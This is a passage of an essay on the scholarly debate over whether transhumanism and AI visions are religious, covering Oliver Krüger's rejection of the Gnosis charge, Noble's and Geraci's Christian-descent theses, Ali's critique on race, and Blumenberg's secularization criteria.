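# Oliver Krüger and the debate over transhumanism and AI as religion

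## Krüger's account of posthumanism and its sources

Transhumanism is a movement that began in California in the 1960s and 1970s and seeks to use technology to extend human life and abilities, including intelligence. A smaller group of writers on robotics, physics and artificial intelligence (AI) goes further. They expect machines to succeed humans, people to live forever as computer simulations, and a superintelligence, a machine mind far above any human one, to solve whatever problems remain. Most of these writers are materialists and several dislike religion, but their hopes resemble religious ones because they include victory over death and a history that moves towards a final fulfilment. Scholars of religion, theologians and transhumanists disagree about what this resemblance means. Some hold that transhumanism is a religion or a secular form of Christianity, and others see an ancient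 heresy in it. Many transhumanists reject all these descriptions.

Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion born in 1973, has written for more than twenty years on whether transhumanism and AI amount to religion. He finds Christian ideas of history in transhumanist and AI visions but doubts that calling them a religion, or a heresy, explains much. According to Fribourg University's *Oliver Krüger*, he studied sociology, archaeology and religious studies at Bonn, did research at Heidelberg and Princeton, and has held the chair for the study of religion at Fribourg in Switzerland since 2007. His doctoral thesis, published in 2004 as *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* ("Virtuality and Immortality"), won the dissertation prize of the German Association for the History of Religion.

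Fifteen years later he published a thorough revision, because the field had shifted. Krüger (2019) recalls in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* that nobody he spoke to at a transhumanist congress in London in 2000 had heard of the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil, and that he wondered whether Kurzweil belonged in the study at all. Some years later he thought the whole movement was a passing fashion of the turn of the millennium. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and the Singularity University, which followed in 2008, proved him wrong. The new edition, which is free to read online, leaves out the first edition's material on androids and adds a good deal on superintelligence. Perez and van Rijn (2022), in *Oliver Krüger, Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, admire it but regret that Krüger cut the fuller discussion of posthumanism and religion to reach a wider public. In that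 discussion he had used posthumanism to question whether religion and science are separate parts of modern society. A shorter English version, *Virtual Immortality* (2021), followed.

Parts of Krüger's argument are easier to follow in his articles. In *Gnosis in Cyberspace?*, Krueger (2005; the journal omitted the umlaut) answers critics who see posthumanism as a heresy. In *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, Krüger (2021) traces the history of the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours and changes life beyond what we can foresee. In 2024 he turned to the debate and asked why secular and religious readings of posthumanist hopes keep coming back.

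### Who carries evolution forward

Krüger insists on separating transhumanists from technological posthumanists, two groups that most writers treat as one. Transhumanism, as he uses the word, goes back to the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, the psychologist and LSD advocate Timothy Leary, and Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. The Extropians around Max More emerged from this milieu in the late 1980s, followed by the World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom, David Pearce and others founded in 1998. Krüger uses "technological posthumanism" for the work of four authors who, from the mid-1980s, based their arguments on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He says they never referred to the transhumanists before the early 2000s.

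Those four authors need a line each:

- Hans Moravec (born 1948), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the first technical description by a scientist of how a person might move into a computer, in *Mind Children* (1988).
- Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Kurzweil's teacher, supplied the idea of the human being as an information-processing machine.
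- Frank Tipler (born 1947), a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that life will fill the cosmos and end in God.
- Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) predicted in 1999 that humans and machines would have merged by 2099, and in 2005 moved the great change up to 2045.

Transhumanism and posthumanism differ in origin, but more importantly in who or what drives development. Transhumanists care about diets, prostheses, drugs to sharpen the mind and the prospects of cryonics, and humans remain the ones driving development. For posthumanists, robots and AI carry evolution forward, and human immortality is, in Krüger's phrase, "a welcome side effect". They still need that side effect because, as Krüger points out, a philosophy made by humans could hardly recommend the end of biological life if it offered the humans concerned nothing. Mind uploading, the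 copying of the information in a brain into a computer so that the person continues there, makes the proposal bearable. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had already described the idea in 1964, but as a comfortable and civilized form of suicide.

Krüger's distinction between transhumanism and technological posthumanism is better suited to classifying arguments than people. Krüger notes that Minsky attended transhumanist congresses and from 1997 sat on the scientific advisory board of Alcor, a cryonics organisation. Kurzweil has co-written self-help books on living long enough to live for ever and takes 150 vitamin pills a day, a practical approach typical of transhumanism. He also speaks of humans merging with machines, so he fits the idea of machines succeeding humans less well than Moravec does. Prohl (2023), in *Oliver Krüger*, finds that the terminology takes getting used to, because much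 of the literature uses "transhumanism" for what Krüger calls technological posthumanism. Readers may also confuse technological posthumanism with "critical" posthumanism, which Krüger regards as close to its opposite. Critical posthumanists such as Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti attack the privileged place of "man" in Western thought and have little interest in mind uploading.

The distinction is still useful because the claim that machines must inherit the earth depends on a theory of history, while the wish for a longer life does not. The search for religious precursors has focused on the claim about machines.

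### The argument against Gnosis

European critics of the 1990s preferred to trace posthumanism to Gnosis, ancient teachings in which the material world is evil and the spirit must escape the body. In 1996 the German cultural theorist Hartmut Böhme called Minsky and Moravec Gnostics, ready to sacrifice the earth and the "grub sack" of the body for a pure sphere of mind. The Californian author Erik Davis coined the term "techgnosis", and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek saw virtual life as an escape from sexuality.

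Krüger thinks these critics had not read much of what they were criticising. Many knew Moravec from one short contribution to an art magazine. Moravec does speak there of an "age of mind", but he goes on to list quantitative gains in wealth, storage and computing speed. The critics also often relied on Michael Heim's book on the metaphysics of virtual reality, which relies in turn on a remark by the computer scientist David Zeltzer. Zeltzer had called virtual reality the Holy Grail of his field, meaning that probably nobody would ever reach it.

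Krüger begins his main argument by defining Gnosticism. In Gnostic teaching, a good and unknown God opposes one or more evil beings who made the visible world. The human mind is a fragment of that God imprisoned in the body, and it can return to a higher order of being through death or knowledge. This teaching leads to contempt for the body, and above all for sex. Krüger then examines whether the posthumanists fit this description.

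Posthumanists don't believe in a soul that could be set free, since they are materialists who treat a human being as a complicated machine. Nor do they object to pleasure. When Tipler's students at Tulane asked whether there would be sex in heaven, he answered that there would be for everyone who wanted it. Each man could have the most beautiful woman whose existence is logically possible, he said, and unrequited love would end. Moravec promised sex without disease, unwanted pregnancy or jealous lovers. Krüger fairly calls these male fantasies, but they are hardly ascetic. People in the simulation eat, touch and choose new bodies. Krüger uses the German distinction between *Körper*, the concrete body, and *Körperlichkeit*, bodily existence in general, to explain that posthumanists want to give up only the concrete body.

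They object to the flesh because it is slow, not because it is evil. All four measure progress by the processing of information, and by that measure circuits are better than neurons. Minsky even complained that football and pop music waste the capacity of good brains. Krüger compares the biological body to the vinyl record after the compact disc arrived. Nobody thought the record wicked, and people took care to transfer the old recordings. Moravec and Tipler want to turn the universe into a thinking thing by technical means, so they do not assume that a higher world already exists. Krüger concludes that the reasoning is "not Gnostic but utilitarian", using "utilitarian" loosely to mean a standard of efficiency, not the doctrine that we should bring about the greatest happiness.

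Moravec's best-known passage is a good test because every later author draws on it and it looks at first like a soul leaving a body. The patient lies in an operating room next to a computer that has the power of a human brain and lacks only a program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand on the brain. Instruments in the hand scan the first few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that behaves as that layer does, installs it in the computer and starts it. The surgeon then repeats the process layer by layer. At the end the surgeon lifts out the hand and, Moravec writes, "your suddenly abandoned body goes into spasms and dies". After a moment of silence and darkness, the patient opens their eyes.

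Most of Moravec's scene supports Krüger. Each step replaces tissue with a program that does the same job and needs a machine to run on, so nothing in the scene is immaterial. Nobody despises the body, which has simply become redundant, and the patient immediately has eyes again. But the passage also shows where the critics got their idea. Moravec calls the operation "transmigration", an old word for the passage of a soul into another body, and a body can only be "abandoned" if the person was something other than the body all along. Krüger concedes part of this when he writes that posthumanists tie identity to a disembodied pattern of information. A critic could therefore still claim that posthumanism separates the person from the flesh, but would have to give up the evil world, the divine spark and the hatred of pleasure. Without those, "Gnosis" means little more than "dualism". Posthumanism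 therefore doesn't meet the definition of Gnosis that the critics themselves rely on, which is all Krüger set out to prove.

### The sources Krüger proposes instead

The argument that the body must be discarded because it is inefficient assumes that a person can be judged by how efficiently they process information. Krüger traces that assumption to the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics in the 1940s. Wiener described neurons as working under much the same conditions as vacuum tubes, and what mattered in both was the message. In 1950 he speculated about scanning a human being and transmitting the result. Krüger sees only a few steps from there to Moravec's idea of storing the message forever.

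Krüger also thinks the posthumanists misapplied their sources. Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver defined information for communications engineers, who need to know how much a line can carry, not what the message means. The posthumanists made this measure the essence of a person. Krüger reads René Descartes as giving thought precedence over the body only in the proof that I exist, whereas the posthumanists made thinking the whole of what we are and dropped the soul. Perez and van Rijn point out that once information processing defines the human, a machine may count as human too, and replacing people with better machines starts to sound plausible.

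To explain why anyone would want such a replacement, Krüger turns to the German philosopher Günther Anders. In a 1956 essay, which *Prometheanism* includes in English translation, Anders described "Promethean shame." Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* defines this as the shame people feel when they measure themselves against the achievements of modern technology, and gives the example of Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, who cannot keep pace with the assembly line and falls into the machine. Anders called man the saboteur of his own achievements, because our products change daily while we, having been born, stay as we are.

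Krüger considers this the basic motif of posthumanism and extends it from factories to film, television and computers. These media surround us with images of people who do not age or die, and living people compare badly with these images. He therefore calls technological posthumanism the most extreme interpretation of recent media. He adds that it is one interpretation among many and that media do not force it on anyone.

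The evidence for shame is weaker than the evidence for cybernetics. Minsky and Moravec explicitly use Wiener's concepts, whereas shame is a feeling that Krüger attributes to them. In the foreword to *Mind Children*, Moravec expresses a parent's pride in artificial children who will outdo us. Such pride may accompany a low opinion of oneself, and Minsky's remarks on football suggest that it does. But this is an interpretation, and one could accept the rest of Krüger's history without it.

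Krüger's history is most detailed on the singularity. Posthumanists and transhumanists trace the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose friend Stanisław Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation about ever faster technical progress and an approaching "essential singularity". In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still better machine, which could design a better one again, so the first would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, wrote in 1983 that beyond a certain point history becomes as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil extended Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in power about every two years, into a Law of Accelerating Returns, under which the exponent of growth itself grows exponentially.

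Krüger replies that laws of accelerating progress are much older than computer chips. French writers such as Fontenelle and the Abbé de Saint-Pierre first worked out a general doctrine of progress around 1700, and Condorcet gave it an influential form in 1795. Edward Gibbon described progress with the same shape as Kurzweil's curve, "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". People who believed in this acceleration could expect the benefits to arrive within their own lifetime, and could expect to share in them if they worked for the cause. Krüger sees the same two motives in the followers of the singularity. Like the German scholar Ernst Benz, he notes that Christians, including Columbus, had also expected time to speed up before the end of the world. Scholars have long disputed whether the Enlightenment idea of progress was itself a secular form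 of Christian hope, and David Noble and Robert Geraci bring their own evidence to that dispute.

The next source Krüger identifies is the American idea of the frontier. For the Puritans of Massachusetts, the frontier separated the moral world from the wilderness, and by the 1840s many Americans believed that God had appointed them to push it west. When the land ran out, Americans applied the metaphor to science. Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's scientific adviser, called his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, and its proposals led to the National Science Foundation. Later, *Star Trek* called space "the final frontier". Krüger presents the singularity as the last of these frontiers, which humans cannot see past but AI crosses to spread through the universe, perhaps taking us along. He finds it significant that Kurzweil's date for it, 2045, falls exactly a hundred years after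 Bush's report, as if Kurzweil were closing the age that Bush had opened. This looks like a coincidence, since Kurzweil based the date on a forecast of computing power.

Posthumanism also contains elements of the Christian end of the world, though the two match only in part. The Book of Revelation describes signs that announce the end, and Kurzweil lists milestones on the way to the singularity. Old age, illness and death disappear in both. But the biblical God judges people by their conduct, while the singularity is open to everyone alive. Revelation also describes the New Jerusalem at length, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil hold that nobody can say what comes after the singularity.

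For the final goal Krüger has a more exact source, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955). Teilhard taught that evolution moves towards the Omega Point, the final union of all life with God. Tipler took over the name openly and identified it with the state in which the universe ends and the amount of information becomes infinite. Kurzweil does not mention Teilhard as a source for his stages of evolution, but Krüger sets the two schemes beside each other:

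| Kurzweil | Teilhard |
|---|---|
| 1. Matter | Cosmogenesis (matter) |
| 2. Life | Biogenesis (life) |
| 3. Brains and mind | Noogenesis (mind) |
| 4. Technology | no counterpart |
| 5. Fusion of human and machine intelligence | no counterpart |
| 6. Superhuman intelligence fills the universe | Convergence of all life in Omega |

The match in the first three rows is weak evidence of influence, since anyone who tells the story of evolution will put matter before life and life before mind. The last row is stronger evidence, because neither biology nor computer science gives a reason why the cosmos should end as a single mind, let alone one that Kurzweil, like Tipler, is prepared to call God. There is also a known route for the idea. Tipler quotes Teilhard, Kurzweil follows Tipler on the colonisation of the universe, and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and New Age authors had spread Teilhard's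 vision for decades before either of them. The rows without a counterpart show that technology is now what leads to Omega.

All this supports Krüger's claim that the singularity has a cultural history. He makes a stronger claim when he writes that it "proves to be a cultural rather than a technological idea", just after saying that he would not judge whether it is feasible. The idea's history, including Condorcet and the Puritans, doesn't show whether Good's machine that designs a better machine can exist.

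### Three positions that define one another

People classify these visions differently, unsurprisingly given their mixed sources. Krüger calls posthumanism Janus-faced because it keeps the outline of salvation history, the Christian view that God directs history towards final redemption, but gives Christ little importance. It can therefore appeal to both believers and unbelievers. In 2021 he still placed the prophets of the singularity along a line, with Tipler at the Christian end, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at the other, and Vinge and Kurzweil somewhere between. Yudkowsky, an atheist, wanted the singularity kept well apart from religion.

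By 2024 Krüger had replaced the line with a triangle of positions. The first is secular: the future is a matter for science, and religion is an obstacle or an embarrassment. Krüger's example is Bostrom. The second is held by theologians who reject transhumanism in the name of traditional Christianity, such as Oliver Dürr, who describes it as a substitute religion full of false mysteries. The third is held by everyone who sees progress and providence as ultimately the same, including Tipler, Kurzweil, liberal theologians like Ron Cole-Turner, and the various Christian, Mormon and Buddhist transhumanists. Krüger thinks this division has lasted at least since the eighteenth-century Deists, who believed in a creator but not in miracles.

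He argues that the debate continues because each side needs the others to define itself. Secular transhumanists and traditional theologians both want a clear border between science and faith, and both simplify the historical record to draw one. When Bostrom and his colleague James Hughes wrote the history of transhumanism, they traced it to critics of religion and played down Teilhard. Dürr chose much the same secular ancestors and left out Tipler, who, like Teilhard, would have blurred the border.

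Krüger bases the model on an idea from the scholars Helge Jordheim and Lorenz Trein, that a society lives in several historical times at once. On this view, we should stop asking whether a secular age has replaced a religious one or continues it, because both stories are ways modern people describe themselves. Krüger extends this idea to the future. Since nobody can check a prophecy about 2045 or the end of the universe, each party can keep reading it in its own way, and the vagueness of the singularity helps the argument continue.

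The triangle model explains rather well why the debate does not end. It is less good at distinguishing between members of the third corner, which includes both a physicist who deduces God from cosmology and a theologian who merely finds transhumanism compatible with the gospel. Krüger himself sometimes takes a position that the model would place in the secular corner. He closes the 2021 article by quoting a character in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* who dismisses the singularity as a "load of religious junk", and adds that Stross had anticipated his conclusion. He ends on the same line in 2024.

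## Noble and Geraci on the Christian pattern in technology and AI

Krüger is one of several scholars who have looked for Christian ideas in people's hopes for technology. Two of the others, David Noble and Robert Geraci, made bolder claims than he does. Noble, a historian at York University in Canada, traced a religious motive in Western technology back a thousand years and wanted people to give it up. Geraci, a scholar of religion now at Knox College in Illinois, found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books on robotics and has mostly limited himself to describing it. The three accounts developed in parallel, but they conflict over when Christian ideas entered these hopes and how anyone could show that they did.

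### Recovering what Adam lost

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), Noble argues that technical progress and religious belief "are merged, and always have been", contrary to the common assumption that they are opposed (quoted in the blog post *The Religion of Technology*, The Frailest Thing, 2011). He meant that the people who built Western technology often believed they were carrying out a divine plan, and that this belief shaped what they hoped their machines would do. His claim is about these beliefs, not about engineers resembling priests or rockets inspiring awe.

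Noble begins with a change in theology. Early medieval Christians regarded the practical arts as a distraction from spiritual things or, at best, a comfort to fallen humanity. In the ninth century John Scotus Erigena, a philosopher at the court of Charles the Bald, gave these arts a religious purpose. God had made Adam in his own image and given him dominion over the earth, but the Fall had obscured that likeness. Erigena taught that humans could recover part of it through the mechanical arts. Felix Stalder's review of *The Religion of Technology* quotes a description of these arts as "man's links with the Divine". The Benedictines put the idea into practice. Scialabba, in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, lists the windmills, watermills, clocks, eyeglasses and metal forges that appeared in and around their monasteries.

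A second idea joined the first around 1200, when the Calabrian abbot Joachim of Fiore taught that history was entering its last age, that of the Holy Spirit. The Franciscan Roger Bacon concluded that inventions would restore Adam's likeness to God and also help Christians withstand the Antichrist. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Revisiting “The Religion of Technology”* (2012), Noble writes that Bacon placed technology in the context of "millenarian prophecy, prediction, and promise". Millenarians expect a thousand-year reign of the saints on earth. From Roger Bacon onwards, the technologists Noble describes look both back to Eden and forward to the millennium.

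Noble traces both motives through the centuries. Columbus sailed believing that the earthly paradise would soon return. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon defined the purpose of science as regaining the dominion over nature that Adam had forfeited, and his English followers saw each discovery as a step towards the millennium. The Freemasons continued the programme in a more secular age and, on Noble's account, were the main force behind the École Polytechnique in Paris, which became the world's leading engineering school. In the United States, Samuel Morse invented the telegraph to spread the Christian message.

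The second half of the book covers atomic weapons, space exploration, AI and genetic engineering. Noble's best material is on space. Wernher von Braun, who built missiles for the Nazis and then rockets for the Americans, became a born-again Christian, and his commanding officer in the space programme became a priest. Astronauts on the first manned flight to the moon broadcast a reading of the opening of Genesis to earth, and Edwin Aldrin took communion on the lunar surface. Noble's account of AI starts with Descartes, who wanted to free the immortal mind from the fallen body, and George Boole, a deeply religious man whose algebra underlies the digital computer. It ends with Moravec's hope of copying the mind and with Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who called the arrival of AI the third great event in the history of the universe, after its creation and the appearance of life. Noble thinks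 genetic engineers go furthest, because they hope to correct creation.

Nearly all the people in this history are men, and Noble thinks its origins explain why. In an earlier book, *A World Without Women* (1992), he argued that medieval clerics made celibacy a mark of superiority and treated women as a spiritual danger. The universities grew out of cathedral schools and kept this ideal. The first scientific institutions then adopted it as what the Center for Christogenesis, summarising Noble, calls a "scientific asceticism". "A Masculine Millennium", an appendix to the 1997 book, extends the argument to bioengineers who dream of reproduction without women.

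Noble draws a political conclusion, writing that technology has so often failed to meet basic human needs because its makers were aiming at something loftier. They were "inspired more by prophets than by profits", and he calls their religion a menace. He wanted to redirect the effort towards worldly and humane ends, which first required people to admit that its present ends are otherworldly.

### How far Noble's evidence reaches

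Noble offers three sorts of evidence for continuity: what thinkers wrote about the purpose of the arts, technologists' private beliefs, and the religious language they used about their work. He also interviewed and corresponded with people in the American space programme. His case is strong for the period up to about 1700 because the thinkers state the link themselves, as Francis Bacon does when he refers to the Fall. The historian Keith Thomas, who reviewed the book severely for The New York Review of Books in 1998, agreed that early modern science had a strongly religious dimension.

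Noble's evidence becomes thinner later on. He admits that most researchers in AI and artificial life were professed agnostics or atheists, yet finds them "mired in an essentially medieval milieu of Christian mythology". To support this, he relies on scientists' choice of words. When a founder of the Human Genome Project spoke of a "vision of the grail", Noble took the remark as a sure sign of medieval influence. Thomas replied that, by the same reasoning, the names of NASA's Mercury and Apollo projects and its Saturn rocket would prove the power of the Roman gods.

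Noble's causal claim is also open to doubt. In two earlier books he had explained modern technology by corporate capitalism and the demands of the US Air Force, and in this one he concedes that military and political pressure led to the funding of the bomb, the space programme and AI. The scholar of religion Michael Barnes suggests in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* that people first wanted better tools and then, in a Christian society, had to show that such tools were godly. As evidence he cites the horse collar, windmills and new ways of making glass, all older than Joachim. Since Noble's line starts with Erigena, three centuries before Joachim, these dates don't settle which came first. Barnes's stronger objection is that Noble never gives the proportion of engineers, astronauts or biologists who connected their work with their faith, so readers can't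 tell whether his examples represent a tradition or are just a collection of striking individuals.

Thomas also cites Japanese inventiveness and Soviet achievements in space, which Christian millenarianism can hardly explain. Much of Noble's thesis still holds. For centuries Christians in the West had religious reasons to value invention, and some Christians at Cape Canaveral still had those reasons. But the evidence doesn't show that religion drove the technology, or that an atheist writing about AI in 1988 inherited the motive.

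### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci needed a science for a dissertation on religion, science and art. He picked robotics because "robots are cool", and found that roboticists were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead. In the resulting article, *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008), he identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation within the present world, the desire for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in Moravec and Kurzweil. Their alienation comes from minds that learn slowly and bodies that die. Their heaven is a universe filled with computation, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", and people enter it by uploading their minds into machines.

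Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that events in Revelation and Apocalyptic AI follow a parallel order. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and creates the New Jerusalem. In Apocalyptic AI, robots first make a paradise for humans on earth, and then machine life replaces biological life.

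For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci studied people as well as texts. He interviewed roboticists and AI researchers and spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Moravec declined to meet him, saying by email that he was too busy making it happen to talk about it. Geraci also interviewed devotees of Second Life, an online world where users live through digital figures they design. His approach was anthropological and synchronic, meaning that he mapped links between communities at one time, whereas Noble had followed an idea across centuries.

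He found the hope of uploading outside the laboratory. Some Second Life users already saw the virtual world as a place where people might move permanently, and philosophers and theologians had begun to discuss the rights and morals of future robots. The publisher's summary goes further and calls Apocalyptic AI "the ideology of choice for online gamers". Interviews with devotees could not establish this about gamers in general, because devotees are the players most likely to want to stay.

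Geraci also argues that promises of salvation bring roboticists prestige and money. He compares them to earlier builders of artificial life, who gained standing from their creations. Clockmakers made extravagant automata to advertise their workshops, and legends that a rabbi had brought a clay golem to life established the rabbi's sacred power. Geraci credits Apocalyptic AI with helping to make robotics and AI a priority at funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation. The claim about prestige is plausible, but the one about funding has the same problem as Noble's history, since governments had military and commercial reasons to pay for robots whatever Moravec wrote. If religious language does attract readers and grants, a writer may also use it without sharing the faith it came from.

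Geraci later held visiting posts at two research institutes in Bangalore and wrote books on science, Hinduism and transhumanism in South India (2018) and on Indian and American views of AI (2022). Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, describes Apocalyptic AI as an American product that has gained enough support for export. That fits his view that it came out of Christianity, but it also shows that Apocalyptic AI can appeal to people without a Christian upbringing.

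In "Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci," a 2026 episode of the podcast *Hunger for Wholeness*, Geraci gave his fullest account of how the borrowing happened. He thinks Moravec used biblical allusions deliberately, though without regarding himself as religious. Kurzweil was comfortable enough with the parallel to speak to Unitarian congregations. Both also lived in a country where Christian ideas reach believers and nonbelievers alike, and where two world wars and the bomb had made the end of the world easy to imagine. Geraci has also become more openly critical of the promises made about AI. He is "on the fence" about superintelligence, and finds it even harder to believe that the owners of wonderful robots would share the wealth.

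### Alienation from the body

Most of Krüger's argument against the charge of Gnosis does not apply to Geraci, although Geraci too describes a dualism of mind and body and people who want to leave the flesh. Gnostics hoped to escape from bodies altogether, while believers in the apocalypses that Geraci has in mind expect new and better ones. The simulated bodies that Krüger cites against the critics fit Geraci's description of purified bodies well.

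The argument bears on the word "alienation". Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt estranged from a world in which the wicked ruled and the righteous suffered, and they expected God to put this right. Moravec complains about slow learning and death. On Geraci's own account, this complaint is close to the one Krüger describes, that the body performs badly. Geraci sometimes makes it sound stronger. In 2006 he wrote that "the body counts for nothing" in this community, which hardly fits Tipler's heaven. Both the apocalypse and the robotics book begin with dissatisfaction and end in a transformed world, but the robotics book lacks the moral conflict between good and evil that gives Revelation its plot.

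### Likeness and descent

Noble and Geraci both claim that beliefs about technology and AI descend from Christian beliefs as well as resembling them. One belief descends from another only if it has the features they share because the other had them. Resemblance can be evidence of descent, but how strong that evidence is depends on how specific the shared features are, whether there was a way for one belief to influence the other, and whether something else would explain the match just as well.

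A loose likeness to the Christian pattern proves little, as a recent example shows. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) applies the pattern to warnings that AI will destroy humanity and finds six stages in them: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to survival, an intervention and a utopia. The saviour is the AI researcher who makes the machine safe. But Thelot accepts that scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second would also count as an intervention. A pattern that broad will fit almost any story of danger and rescue, whether or not its author knew the Book of Revelation.

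Philosophers debated the same problem on a larger scale after the Second World War. Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress is the Christian history of salvation in worldly form. Christians had taught Europeans to see history as a single course with a goal, and the philosophers of progress kept this idea but moved the goal from heaven to earth. Hans Blumenberg attacked this secularization thesis in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). The word "secularization" had once meant the state's seizure of church property, and Blumenberg thought that Löwith's use of it still implied an accusation of theft. He argued that anyone who makes the accusation has to identify the property, show that it originally belonged to Christianity, and show that the modern side took it.

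Blumenberg denied that the idea of progress meets these conditions. Christians expected an event that would break into history from outside, whereas believers in progress project what they already see happening around them into the future. He allowed that modern thinkers inherited questions from Christianity. It had offered an account of history as a whole, and when that account lost authority people still expected one, so philosophers stretched the modest idea of progress to provide it.

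The singularity falls awkwardly between his two types. Kurzweil reaches it by extending a curve, which is progress in Blumenberg's sense, but the curve leads to a break after which nobody can predict anything, and that looks much more like the end of the world. Blumenberg's conditions are easier to apply to the separate claims:

- Francis Bacon's hope of regaining Adam's dominion passes. The property is clear, its owner is Christian, and Bacon says where he got it.
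- Tipler's Omega Point passes too, since Tipler names Teilhard.
- Immortality fails on ownership, because people in many religions have hoped for it.
- Geraci's two-stage paradise is more specific, but anyone who expects robots to improve steadily will predict that they become useful before they become superior.

Geraci has weakened his own case on immortality. In the 2024 article he says that believers in the singularity "borrowed" their idea of a radical break in history from apocalyptic Christianity. He then turns to a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. They held that people everywhere want perfect health and endless life, and invent gods to trade with because no human can supply these things. Geraci suggests that when the gods lose credibility, people turn to scientists. He admits that nobody can prove the theory. If it is right, though, engineers would hope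 for immortality even if Christianity had never existed.

This may be why Krüger calls the religious parallels in images of immortality "somewhat banal" and emphasizes the view of history instead. The wish not to die needs no special explanation, but the idea of a final cosmic mind in Teilhard and Kurzweil does. Geraci also writes about history, so he and Krüger differ in emphasis.

At the other extreme, some writers make transhumanism's descent from Christianity true almost by definition. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, calls the movement a survival of Christian ideology in secular form, and relies on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's statement that a secularised concept "remains religious". By that rule, the absence of God from a transhumanist text counts as a sign that its religion is well hidden, so no text could count against the thesis. Blumenberg had objected to this habit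 of finding a hidden theological meaning beneath everything modern.

Krüger sides with neither Löwith nor Blumenberg. He thinks both drew too firm a line between providence and progress because they had in mind the anticlerical philosophers of eighteenth-century France. The historian David Spadafora found that in Britain, Joseph Priestley, David Hartley, Adam Ferguson, Richard Price and most of their contemporaries regarded progress as God's programme, which advanced as humanity matured and would bring complete happiness only at the end of time. Priestley believed that people had a duty to use their God-given abilities to further it. Because these men believed in both providence and progress, their idea of progress was not taken away from Christianity. They were as enthusiastic as the French about medicine, education and machines, and they expected science to strengthen religion.

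Spadafora's evidence supports Noble more than one might expect, since it shows that faith and technical hope were still merged well into the Enlightenment. Krüger even says that the Christian history of salvation was the main force behind ideas of progress in the United States. He disagrees with Noble about how these ideas were passed down. His account starts only with the Enlightenment and doesn't rely on Benedictines or Freemasons. Because it is a history of expectations, he doesn't have to show that religious belief led anyone to build a machine.

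Noble's technologists also want to restore a perfection that Adam once had, while Kurzweil expects something that has never existed. Krüger's later line therefore suits AI better, although he too wrote in 2024 of regaining Milton's lost paradise. Noble is still the better guide to the monks and Francis Bacon.

### Ali's criticism

Syed Mustafa Ali, of the Open University in Britain, accuses Geraci of leaving out race. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”, or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he notes that Geraci's book recommends a method attentive to gender, class and ethnicity but then sets most of these aside. Ali found only two references to race in the works by Geraci he consulted. He asks who is included when Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", and how anyone can discuss escape from the human body without mentioning skin, which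 people have so often used to rank bodies.

Ali's most telling example concerns Joachim of Fiore, who identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem from the crusaders, as a figure of the Antichrist. Noble reports this, but Geraci, who cites Noble on the use of technology against the Antichrist, never says who the Antichrist was. Geraci's book presents Islam as a source of ideas about alchemy and artificial humans. Ali argues that Islam was above all the enemy against which Christian Europe defined itself, and that a history of Western apocalyptic thought is incomplete if it leaves out this role.

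Ali then offers his own theory. He argues that Europeans once divided the world into humans and sub-humans, and that now that others have claimed the status of human, a new division between humans and transhumans maintains the old distance. He connects this with "White Crisis", the recurring fear among white people that they are losing their dominance, and suggests that talk of AI as a threat to human existence may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving that dominance. He says the crisis contributes to transhumanism but does not claim it is the sole cause.

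Ali shows that the omission is real. His larger theory claims a line of descent as long as Noble's, and it carries the same burden of proof. He points out that the people who promote Apocalyptic AI are overwhelmingly white, male and Western, and that their movement has grown at a time of racial anxiety. Neither fact shows that the anxiety motivated them. Thelot makes similar observations but argues more modestly that stories of salvation always determine who gets saved, and that access to an uploaded heaven would probably depend on money.

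Geraci did not defend himself against the criticism. In their introduction to the journal symposium where it appeared, he and Simon Robinson called it a "powerful remonstrance" that reveals the importance of critical race theory to their field. Five years later, Geraci opened his article on robots and religion by stating that the study of religion arose as a tool of empire. He drew on that history to urge humans not to treat an artificial mind, if one is ever created, as colonisers had treated the people they ruled.

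## Tirosh-Samuelson, Singler and the question whether transhumanism is a religion

Noble and Geraci asked where technologists' hopes came from. Whether transhumanism is a religion is a separate question, because a movement can take ideas from Christianity without becoming a religion, and a new religion need not draw on Christianity at all. The answer depends on what counts as a religion and on what transhumanists do. Scholars have put far more effort into defining religion than into studying transhumanists.

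### A secularist faith

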